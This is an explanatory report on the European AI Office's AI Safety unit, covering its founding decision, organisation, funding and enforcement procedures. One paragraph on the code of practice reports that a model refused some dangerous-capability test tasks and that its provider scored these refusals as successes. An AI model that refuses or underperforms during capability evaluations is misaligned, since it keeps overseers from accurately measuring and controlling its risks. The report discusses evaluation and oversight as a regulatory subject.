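# The European AI Office's AI Safety Unit: its founding and its place in the Office

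## The January 2024 Decision that created the AI Office

The European Artificial Intelligence Office, or AI Office, is the part of the European Commission that implements the EU's AI Act and enforces its rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind chatbots. One of its units, AI Safety, dates from June 2024 and deals with the most capable of these models. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office a few months earlier and already listed much of the work that the unit does today.

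### The Commission, the AI Act and systemic risk

The Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes laws to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, and it also enforces some of those laws. Its departments are called directorates-general. Each is divided into directorates, led by directors, and each directorate is divided into units, led by heads of unit. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT) is responsible for digital policy. The AI Office is a directorate of DG CNECT, and the AI Safety unit's code, CNECT.A.3, reflects its place there.

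The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, and grades them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Most other systems pose little or no risk. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The rules on general-purpose models form a separate chapter, and only the Commission has authority under it.

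The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems. The recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, add a rule of thumb. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and has learned from a large amount of data without human labelling at every step. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for the firms that build on it, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters, architecture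 and usage information public. This exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk.

Providers whose models carry systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that use it. The Commission's examples are lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and problems controlling autonomous models. Because the definition depends on what the most advanced models can do, the threshold rises as they improve.

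Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. In early 2025 the Commission cited an estimate that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate models below it based on criteria such as number of users or access to tools. Providers of models with systemic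 risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Why the Office came before the law

Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The Commission adopted its Decision on 24 January 2024, while the two legislators were still examining the text of their deal, as Agence Europe noted in *European Commission prepares to establish future 'European Artificial Intelligence Office'*. The Official Journal published the Decision on 14 February, and it entered into force on 21 February. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July. The Office therefore existed for more than five months without the law it was created for, and the Decision's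 articles refer throughout to "the forthcoming Regulation".

According to Recital 8, the Decision had to take effect urgently, before the Act was adopted, because the Commission wanted preparation for the Act to start "as soon as possible". The recital also allows for the Decision to be revised once the Act is in place. The early start allowed time for preparation but little else, because the powers over companies had to come from the Act.

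Baccini (2024) reports in *Brussels, office created to coordinate European policies on artificial intelligence* that the Commission presented the new Office as part of a package of support for start-ups and smaller firms, which also promised privileged access to European supercomputers for training models. This matches the Decision, which gave the Office a promotional task as well as a regulatory one.

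### What the Decision provides

Article 1 establishes the Office and places it in the administrative structure of DG CNECT. Recital 6 states that the Office is subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan, which sets out the department's work for the year. A footnote clarifies that, despite its name, the AI Office is not a "European Office" within the meaning of the EU's Financial Regulation.

The Office's first mission, under Article 2(1), is to implement and enforce the AI Act. Article 2(2) adds four tasks: contributing to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives, helping the Commission benefit from AI, supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI, and monitoring AI markets and technologies. The third task explicitly includes competitiveness and economic growth, and directs the Office to work with start-ups. Promoting AI could conflict with enforcing rules on it,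 but the Decision neither ranks these two missions nor assigns them to separate staff.

The work on general-purpose models is in the first four points of Article 3(1):

- (a) developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating what the models can do, in particular very large models with systemic risks;
- (b) monitoring how the rules on models and systems apply, especially where one provider develops both;
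- (c) monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks, including by responding to alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts;
- (d) investigating possible infringements, which includes collecting complaints, conducting evaluations and assisting in the preparation of Commission decisions.

Points (a) and (c) most closely describe the later AI Safety unit, which is responsible for the risks, evaluation and supervision of general-purpose models. Its remit also covers the monitoring of models in (b) and the evaluations in (d), but infringement cases also need legal work, which falls to the Office's separate Regulation and Compliance unit. Under (d), the Office assists in preparing decisions that the Commission takes.

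Most of the Office's remaining tasks are administrative. It coordinates its enforcement work with the enforcement of the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets, and supports national authorities on banned practices and high-risk systems. Under Article 3(2), it helps draft guidelines and secondary legislation, runs the secretariat of the AI Board, in which the member states sit, and encourages codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance. According to Recital 7, the new Office does not change the powers of national authorities, EU agencies or other Commission departments.

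Under Articles 4 to 7, the Office is to set up forums with AI developers and with the open-source community, consult scientists and civil society, and work with other EU bodies and foreign governments. One provision, in Article 5, bears directly on safety. It names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of Commission scientists outside the Office, as a partner for evaluating and testing general-purpose models. The Centre's original job was to examine the algorithms of large online platforms, and it is the only testing partner that the Decision names.

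Article 8 covers the financing. Officials were to come from DG CNECT's existing staff, either already working on AI or moved from elsewhere in the department. The Commission would pay for external staff, such as contract agents, by redeploying administrative money from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital projects. The programme's AI portion would cover operating costs.

The European Commission's Decision names no director or units, sets no staff number, and makes no provision for a team dedicated to safety. It also gives the Office no legal personality, the status that lets a body sign contracts, hold property or appear in court in its own name. Because the Decision does not set out the Office's internal structure, the Commission was free to choose one, and five months later it divided the Office into five units. The Commission could also merge or rename the AI Safety unit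 without amending the Decision.

### Agency or department

Parliament had wanted a stronger body. The Commission's 2021 proposal left enforcement to national authorities, with an AI Board to coordinate them. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office that would be close to a new EU agency. It would have its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would be independent but accountable to Parliament and Council, PYMNTS reported in *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. There was broad agreement that enforcement had to be effective, but conservative members and some member states had already resisted any AI enforcement agency, according to Competition Policy International in *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*.

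Parliament kept the plan in its negotiating position of June 2023. Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an Office with legal personality that would act "in full independence". Member states would steer it through a management board, on which the Commission would sit alongside the EU's data protection supervisor and its agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

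The negotiations with the Council removed most of that. Euractiv (2024) reported the day before the Decision that the Office had been reduced to a part of the Commission, though with a separate budget line. It added that the Office's autonomy was still a sensitive matter inside the Commission, where it was unclear whether the Office would have its own political objectives or merely extend the unit then responsible for the AI Act. The adopted text falls between these two possibilities. The tasks in Article 2(2) extend well beyond the AI Act, but DG CNECT's management plan governs the work, and the money comes from a programme that already existed.

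Parliament had asked for an independent agency, which could have opened a case that the Commission's political leadership found inconvenient. The Office instead became a directorate, which answers to a director-general and, above that, to the commissioners. But Parliament's version would have had to wait for the Act, while the Commission could create a directorate on its own authority, and did so less than seven weeks after the political agreement. Parliament also obtained central enforcement for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had not included.

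### Doubts about staff and money

Within about a week of the adoption, national governments were questioning the plan. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet) draws on the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and the member states' diplomats. Several countries, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how the Commission would redistribute the Digital Europe money, which was meant for projects in fields such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. They also wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. France objected to the timing because there was still no official deal on the AI Act. The Commission replied that no additional financing had been planned in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. It expected to need about 100 people, 20 from its own staff and 80 from outside.

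The European Commission's *Draft Amending Budget No 1 to the General Budget 2024* (2024) gave a fuller answer on 29 February. The 2021 proposal had assumed entirely national implementation and estimated 10 staff at EU level, including staff for the data protection supervisor. The December 2023 agreement brought far more tasks, and the estimate rose to 100 staff from 2025, of whom 20 would hold permanent posts and 80 would be external. The Commission could have reassigned ten people, but it argued that reassigning a hundred would jeopardise other critical work. The part of the long-term budget that pays for EU administration also had no margin left. The Commission therefore proposed changing the remarks on a Digital Europe budget line, which state what the money may pay for, so that the line could cover the external staff.

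Parliament agreed with evident reluctance on 25 April 2024. In its resolution on *Draft amending budget No 1/2024* (European Parliament, 2024), it called the arrangement a "workaround solution", acceptable "only as a temporary fix", and asked for a lasting solution from the administrative budget after 2027. It blamed both the Commission's "self-imposed stable staffing policy" and the Council's refusal to address administrative spending. It also noted that the new recruits would have no part in carrying out the programme that funded them. The capitals' unease about the source of the money was reasonable, because four-fifths of the planned workforce depended on a programme that had other purposes and was due to end in 2027.

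### The Office in the AI Act

The AI Act, published in July 2024, built on the Decision and did not make the Office separate from the Commission. Article 3(47) refers to the Decision of 24 January and defines the AI Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to AI governance and to the oversight of AI systems and general-purpose models. It also says that references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission", so any task or power the Act gives the Office legally belongs to the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission is to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states are to facilitate the Office's tasks.

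In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the Office's exclusive competence over certain AI systems and specified its investigative powers. The regulation's new articles are worded as if the Office took decisions in its own name, but the definition in Article 3(47) is unchanged, so these powers also belong to the Commission.

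The same regulation responded to the old complaint about resources. Article 64 now has a third paragraph, shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page, which entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcing the Act. A recital also mentions a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither provision changes the budgetary procedure. The Office can cite them when the institutions negotiate the next budget, but they do not guarantee it a particular sum or number of posts.

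## The June 2024 reorganisation into five units

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the internal structure that its January Decision had left open for the AI Office. According to the press release, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the Office would have five units and two advisers from 16 June.

### From Directorate A to AI Office

Most of this structure already existed. Directorate A of DG CNECT, then called Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry, had handled AI policy for years under its director, Lucilla Sioli, an economist who joined the Commission in 1997. The directorate also made policy on semiconductors, coordinated the EU's strategy for digitising industry, and supported research in microelectronics, photonics and robotics, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a profile on the OECD's events site. The Commission turned this directorate into the AI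 Office and kept Sioli at its head. Formal approval of the restructuring came sooner than Sioli had predicted, according to Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*.

Two editions of the EU's official directory show which units were new. In April, the EU Publications Office's *EU Whoiswho* (2024) listed four units in Directorate A: robotics and AI, AI policy, microelectronics and photonics, and the digital transformation of industry. The German edition of 16 June, the EU Publications Office's *Amtliches Verzeichnis der Europäischen Union* (2024), calls Directorate A "KI-Büro", German for AI Office. The two AI units and the industry unit keep their numbers and heads but have new names, and the industry unit's name now refers to AI innovation and policy coordination. Microelectronics and its head, Pierre Chastanet, have moved to Directorate C, which deals with supercomputing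 and quantum technology.

AI Safety took the number A.3, which microelectronics had left free, but inherited nothing else from it. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) called the unit "newly created" three days before the reorganisation took effect. The June directory skips from unit 2 to unit 4, presumably because unit 3 did not yet have a head. AI for Societal Good was also new to the directorate, but in April its head, Martin Bailey, had led another unit in the department, Directorate C's Technologies for Smart Communities, a name that does not appear in the June directory. AI Safety is therefore the only one of the five units without a visible predecessor.

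| Unit | Task announced in May 2024 | Head in June 2024 | Position in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development; coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop generative models and bring them into industry | Cécile Huet | Unit A.1, same head |
| A.2 Regulation and Compliance | Coordinates uniform application of the AI Act with member states; contributes to investigations and administers sanctions | Kilian Gross | Unit A.2 (AI policy), same head |
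| A.3 AI Safety | Identifies systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models; works on mitigation, evaluation and testing | Vacant | None |
| A.4 AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees the EU's AI strategy; monitors trends and investment; encourages firms to adopt AI; supports real-world testing | Małgorzata Nikowska | Unit A.4 (digital industry), same head |
| A.5 AI for Societal Good | Runs international projects on uses such as weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and reconstruction | Martin Bailey | None in Directorate A; head came from unit C.3 |

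Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) called Gross's unit the most important of the five. That was a reasonable judgement in May 2024, because the Office's first deadlines were for legal work. It had to produce guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on the banned practices within six months of the Act's entry into force.

The two advisers work outside the units. According to the press release, the Office works "under the guidance of a Lead Scientific Adviser", who ensures scientific excellence in the evaluation of models. This post was new, and its subject overlaps most with the AI Safety unit's. The other adviser handles international affairs and follows up on the Commission's commitment to work with partners abroad. The Commission adapted this post from an existing one. In April the EU Publications Office listed Juha Heikkilä as DG CNECT's Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, and by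 June the title had become adviser for international aspects of AI.

The day after the new structure took effect, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that only the posts of head of AI Safety and scientific adviser were still vacant. These were the posts most directly concerned with testing models. The Commission could fill the other management posts at once because it already employed people who did similar work.

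### The first remit of AI Safety

The press release describes the AI Safety unit's remit in one sentence. The unit was to focus on the "identification of systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models", on "possible mitigation measures", and on "evaluation and testing approaches".

This description is narrower than the unit's name suggests. It leaves out AI systems such as recruitment software, which can also be unsafe, and general-purpose models that carry no systemic risk. "Very capable" loosely matches "high-impact capabilities", the term the AI Act uses. The description also covers only technical work. Investigations and sanctions are listed under Regulation and Compliance, although an investigation of a model would depend on the kind of evidence that AI Safety produces.

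The Commission soon described the unit's job more broadly. In a December 2024 vacancy notice, it wrote that AI Safety deals with the technological side of safety work, implements the rules on general-purpose models and contributes to the Office's international outreach (European Commission, 2024). Implementing the rules brought the unit closer to enforcement, and the outreach gave it a share of the international work that the adviser and AI for Societal Good were already doing.

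### Promotion and enforcement under one director

Three of the five units fund AI or encourage its use. On the day of the announcement, Brandstätter and Hersey (2024) observed in *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance* that the units would promote the technology as well as regulate it. The reorganisation partly separated these two missions, which the January Decision had left undivided, because the officials who award research money no longer work in the same unit as those who assess risks. But all five heads of unit report to Sioli, and the same scientific adviser guides the whole Office.

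The units' subject matter also overlaps. Excellence in AI and Robotics supports the development of generative models through GenAI4EU. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination helps set up AI Factories, centres that give developers access to European supercomputers. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out AI under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. According to the press release, the shared aim of these activities is for general-purpose models made in Europe and trained on EU supercomputers to be used in products across the economy. AI Safety examines the most capable general-purpose models. AI for Societal Good has the least in common with AI Safety because it works on applications rather than the models behind them.

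The Commission presented the combination as a strength. In the Spanish version of its press release, *La Comisión crea una Oficina de IA para reforzar el liderazgo* (2024), Commissioner Thierry Breton said the Office would have the expertise to implement the Act and would also foster a competitive European AI industry. Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager stressed that it would evaluate and test general-purpose models together with developers and scientists.

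There are good practical reasons for this view. Few officials understand how developers build large models, but a regulator that also funds research meets people who do. Officials who run sandboxes learn where the rules are unclear or needlessly costly, and can tell the colleagues who write the guidelines. A single director can also stop two parts of the Commission from giving a company contradictory advice. Finally, the Office's full powers over model providers were not due to take effect until August 2026, so in 2024 a directorate devoted to enforcing the rules on models would have had no cases to bring for two years.

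The main argument against the arrangement is that it gives the Office conflicting incentives. If a European company trained a model with EU support and the model passed the threshold for systemic risk, one unit would have an interest in the project's success, while another would have to look for reasons to demand changes. If they disagreed, the matter would go to a director responsible for both results. A conflict can also arise over the large American developers, which the Office does not fund, because restrictions on a widely used foreign model would slow the adoption of AI that A.4 is meant to encourage. Foreign providers could also suspect the Office of treating European models more gently.

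The Office's role in promoting AI has grown since. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, written for the Office's first anniversary, the Office coordinates the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for making Europe competitive in AI. The plan provides for 13 AI Factories and up to five much larger "gigafactories", for which the Commission wants to mobilise €20 billion. It also aims to reduce regulatory burdens and make the AI Act easier to implement. The Office therefore enforces the Act while coordinating a plan to reduce the burden on the companies it covers. Simpler procedures need not weaken supervision, but the Office can more easily show that it has simplified procedures than that it has prevented harm.

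Counting units makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Two of the original five units handle enforcement, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, from 2026, reports that more than a quarter of the staff work on AI safety. Infringement decisions also legally belong to the Commission, so Sioli could not close a major case alone. This protects against favouritism by a single official, but less well against a Commission that has made competitiveness a priority.

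DG CNECT already had a different model in Directorate F, Platforms Policy and Enforcement, which applied the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. In the April directory, its four units covered regulatory compliance, digital services, digital markets, and technological and economic assessment. None of their titles mentioned funding research or industry. The Commission could have built a similar directorate for AI and left the research money elsewhere. The case for doing so is stronger now than in 2024, because the argument from timing no longer applies.

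### Criticism of the set-up

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society organisation that campaigns on AI and fundamental rights, objected to how the Commission had set up the Office. Its European branch, CAIDP Europe, published a short analysis, *EU AI Office* (2024), between the announcement and the start date. The analysis welcomed the timing but regretted the "opacity" around the Office's creation, and called for a real consultation on the contents of each unit. It called the Office a "slight adaptation" of Directorate A.

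That description is accurate for the management, since the director and three of the four heads of unit stayed. But it understates the change in subject matter, because the directorate gave up microelectronics and gained a unit for a task that no part of it had previously had as its own. The complaint about opacity is partly justified, because the press release did not name the heads of unit, divide the planned staff among the units, or explain how the units would work together. However, the Commission did publish the tasks of all five units more than two weeks before they took effect, and it held a public webinar with questions from the audience.

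CAIDP Europe also raised several points of substance:

- It asked what part the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers would play, since that department is responsible for fundamental rights and data protection. None of the five task descriptions mentions fundamental rights, although protecting them is one of the Act's stated purposes.
- It asked whether the Office would have a platform for coordinating with the enforcers of the digital services and digital markets laws. The January Decision required such coordination but created no body for it. The directories suggest why this mattered: in June 2024 the AI Office reported to one deputy director-general, Thomas Skordas, and the platforms directorate to another, Renate Nikolay. The lowest official in charge of both was the director-general, Roberto Viola.
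- It asked how the Office would apply a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice from March 2024 on free access to harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show compliance. Without access, citizens cannot check whether a product meets the standard or whether the standard meets the law.

The question about fundamental rights affects the AI Safety unit most. Systemic risk includes harm to these rights, so the unit cannot limit its work to dangers such as weapons development or loss of control. Its first remit included no guidance on how to weigh these harms or which other department to consult about them.

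### The sixth unit

The Office has since gained a sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Science. The Dutch version of its web page, the European Commission's *Europees AI-bureau*, still listed five units on 26 March 2025. The anniversary text from data.europa.eu lists six, and it dates from before October 2025, because it describes a strategy the Commission launched that month as still to come. The Office most likely added the unit on 1 July 2025. *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that DG CNECT planned a major restructuring for that day to strengthen its work on platforms, AI and cybersecurity.

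The sixth unit appears to be largely an existing team moved into the Office. Its head is Saila Rinne, who in June 2024 was acting head of the eHealth, Well-Being and Ageing unit in the directorate for digital society and cybersecurity. According to the European Cancer Organisation's page *Saila Rinne*, the team handles policy and investment in areas such as genomics, medical imaging data and "virtual human twins", computer models of a patient's body. The move added a fourth unit to the promotional side of the Office and none to enforcement. By contrast, the plan Bertuzzi reported for online platforms split the enforcement directorate into two, one with a societal focus and one with an economic one.

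The AI Safety unit kept its original name through these changes. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, a page updated after 7 May 2026, lists it among the six units and still includes both advisers' posts. Sioli still directs the Office, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, but Gross, the first head of Regulation and Compliance, now runs Directorate C.

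## How AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance divide the work

Two units of the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. AI Safety (A.3) works only on these models, while Regulation and Compliance (A.2) implements the AI Act as a whole. The Act mentions neither unit. The Commission has described their work in four public texts: the May 2024 press release on the Office's structure, a vacancy notice for each unit in 2025, and a joint recruitment call in July 2026. It wrote these texts to inform the public or attract applicants, so they are a fairly good guide to what a unit does but a poor guide to what it does not do.

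### How AI Safety moved into enforcement

In the press release, the European Commission mentioned investigations and sanctions only under Regulation and Compliance. The law firm CMS singled out that unit as particularly important in practice.

A year later, in May 2025, the Commission described enforcement as shared. In a notice advertising for a lawyer to lead a team in A.2 on the technical requirements for high-risk systems, it wrote that A.2 ensures the implementation and enforcement of the model rules "together with unit A.3" (European Commission, 2025). The notice did not mention investigations or sanctions, and most of the description was about legislation, guidance and coordination.

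The vacancy notice for A.3 followed in August 2025, when model providers' duties began to apply. It advertised a post for an administrative agent and listed the unit's tasks (European Commission, 2025). AI Safety now drafted the decisions by which the Commission demands documents and answers from providers, and its enforcement work extended to "investigating possible violations". The agent would also file enforcement documents, so the unit evidently expected to handle its own case files.

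The wording changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but the work may have changed less. AI Safety had no head when the Commission wrote the press release, and a one-sentence remit could hardly cover everything. There is also no evidence that A.2 gave up investigations. But the Commission stopped presenting technical assessment and enforcement as the work of separate units. This makes practical sense because whoever drafts a request for information about a model has to know which test results to ask for and understand the answer.

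A drawback of this arrangement is that AI Safety's officials may have to investigate a company they have been advising, because the unit works directly with the leading providers on compliance. They could be slow to find fault with safeguards they had discussed with the company without objecting. Involving a second unit in the case reduces this risk.

In July 2026 the Commission recruited for both units at once. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites contract agents to join the Office's "enforcement team". Recruits will go mainly to A.2 or A.3, depending on their strengths and on the Office's needs. The call divides the work by profession:

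- Technology specialists develop benchmarks, evaluate models and systems, and monitor emerging risks.
- Legal officers contribute to secondary legislation, guidelines, codes of practice and standards.
- Operations specialists keep track of contacts with providers, prepare briefings and flag missed deadlines.
- Paralegals manage case files, organise evidence and draft correspondence.

According to the call, technology specialists and legal officers both investigate possible infringements in "multidisciplinary case teams". This description is the clearest public evidence of how the Office intends to run an investigation. One sentence mistakenly refers to work in DG CNECT's Platforms directorate, which suggests that the Commission adapted the call from one for staff who enforce the digital services rules. The call does not specify which unit leads a case team or who decides if the technology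 specialists and legal officers disagree. A disagreement that the two heads of unit could not settle would go to the director.

### The division of tasks

The two 2025 notices give the most detailed picture of the split.

| Area | Regulation and Compliance (A.2) | AI Safety (A.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and methods | Coordinates implementing acts and guidance; follows the work on standards | Develops testing protocols; leads the design of model cards, which document a model's properties |
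| High-risk AI systems | Handles technical requirements and the overlap with product safety law | No task described |
| Code of practice for models | Facilitates the drafting | Monitors compliance |
| Scientific panel | Sets it up | Works with it and responds to its alerts |
| Member states | Provides the AI Board's secretariat; works with national authorities | No task described |
| Companies | Runs the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early preparation, and a service desk | Works directly with leading model providers |
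| Individual models | Shares responsibility for enforcement with A.3 | Assesses capabilities and risks; prepares information requests; investigates possible violations |
| International work | Contributes to outreach, including at the OECD and the Council of Europe | Represents the EU in AI safety initiatives |

Regulation and Compliance mostly produces rules and runs the bodies that the Act requires, while AI Safety applies the rules to particular models. Regulation and Compliance also coordinates the administration of the Office's staff and money with the director.

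The code of practice shows what can go wrong where the two units' work meets. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the code requires disclosure at certain stages of development but lets providers define what is relevant. Her example is OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused a task, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible but objects that the report does not distinguish it from a purely technical one. She proposes that the next version of the code require providers to disclose such judgements using a public classification that the Office would maintain.

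If she is right, the officials who monitor compliance in A.3 will notice the gaps first. But A.2 facilitated the drafting of the code, and the Commission has not described how A.3's experience would inform a revision. The units could easily solve this by revising the code together. The July 2026 call suggests they might, since it lists contributions to codes of practice among the tasks of legal officers in either unit.

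### From an alert to a fine

Article 88 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the implementation to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the Office has "sole authority" over the rules, which fairly describes the practice, although the powers legally belong to the Commission. The article also preserves the Commission's "powers of organisation", so the Commission can divide the work among units as it likes and change this later.

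To see how the two units' tasks fit together, suppose members of the scientific panel find that a model on the EU market is much better at helping with cyberattacks than its provider reported.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", for example when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, and must decide whether to act under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel replies.

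According to the August 2025 notice, AI Safety is responsible for responding to the alert. But the Office must inform the AI Board before it launches any measure, and A.2 provides the Board's secretariat. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat, and the rules do not specify which unit contributes the Office's share. Two weeks is too short for one unit to finish an analysis before another starts a legal review, so the units would have to work on the alert at the same time.

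**The request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask the provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Office may first start a "structured dialogue", which suits AI Safety because the unit already deals with the leading providers. A.3 also prepares the formal request, and the August notice matches the law most closely at this step.

The panel can also trigger such a request. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of at least a third of the members and must explain why the panel cannot do its work without the information. The Office then weighs the request against the need to protect the provider's trade secrets. This is partly a legal judgement, and neither vacancy notice assigns it to a unit.

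Under Article 92, the Office can test the model after consulting the Board if the documents are insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is running, and receive every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider may have to switch off any logging that would let it see how the Commission tests the model, so that it can't work out what the testers are looking for.

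AI Safety's testing protocols and risk assessments are clearly part of evaluating models. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It has to check, among other things, whether an expert had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The notices do not say which unit makes this check or drafts the decision demanding access. A panel member who voted for an alert about a model could later test that model. The 2025 rules require the Commission to consider whether an evaluation would compromise an expert's current work for the panel, but not whether the earlier vote would compromise the evaluation.

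If the tests confirm the panel's suspicion, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Alternatively, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of an infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep the model off the market in the meantime.

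The described tasks divide less clearly between the units here. AI Safety has the expertise to judge whether a new filter would stop the model from helping attackers. A.2 has the lawyers to assess whether a withdrawal is proportionate, a legal question that the provider could take to court. The August notice covers "other enforcement measures" in general terms but mentions neither withdrawal nor recall. A mixed case team would most plausibly prepare such a decision.

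Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules on models, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then ask to see the file, but must rely on outside lawyers and experts for unredacted documents. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, excluding any time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision.

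Only the 2024 press release connects a unit with sanctions, and it assigns their administration to Regulation and Compliance (A.2). Neither of the 2025 notices mentions fines, and the 2026 call lists them as a power of the whole Office. Regulation and Compliance is still the unit more likely to prepare a fine, but the evidence is one phrase written before the Act entered into force.

### What the AI omnibus changes

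The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 package of amendments, leaves the Commission free to organise the Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office's wider supervision covers AI systems when the same company or corporate group also provides the underlying general-purpose model. This supervision also covers AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products with their own safety laws, in law enforcement and border management, and in the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026.

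The amendments add work that involves both units, without moving tasks from one to the other. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model is an AI system, and the 2025 notices place systems with A.2 and models with A.3. If the chatbot manipulates users in a way that the Act bans, investigators will need to know the law on banned practices. They will also need AI Safety's testing skills to find out whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it.

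The July 2026 call fits this wider role better than the older notices do. It requires technology specialists to evaluate both models and systems, and mentions joint investigations with member states. National authorities still supervise most AI systems, so some cases will involve them, and A.2 is the unit that already works with them.

### The first enforcement steps

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 but cannot yet use them fully against older models. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

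The new powers came with new sources of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a complaints tool for the AI systems that the Office supervises. The Commission also opened a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. The announcement does not identify the unit that will read these reports.

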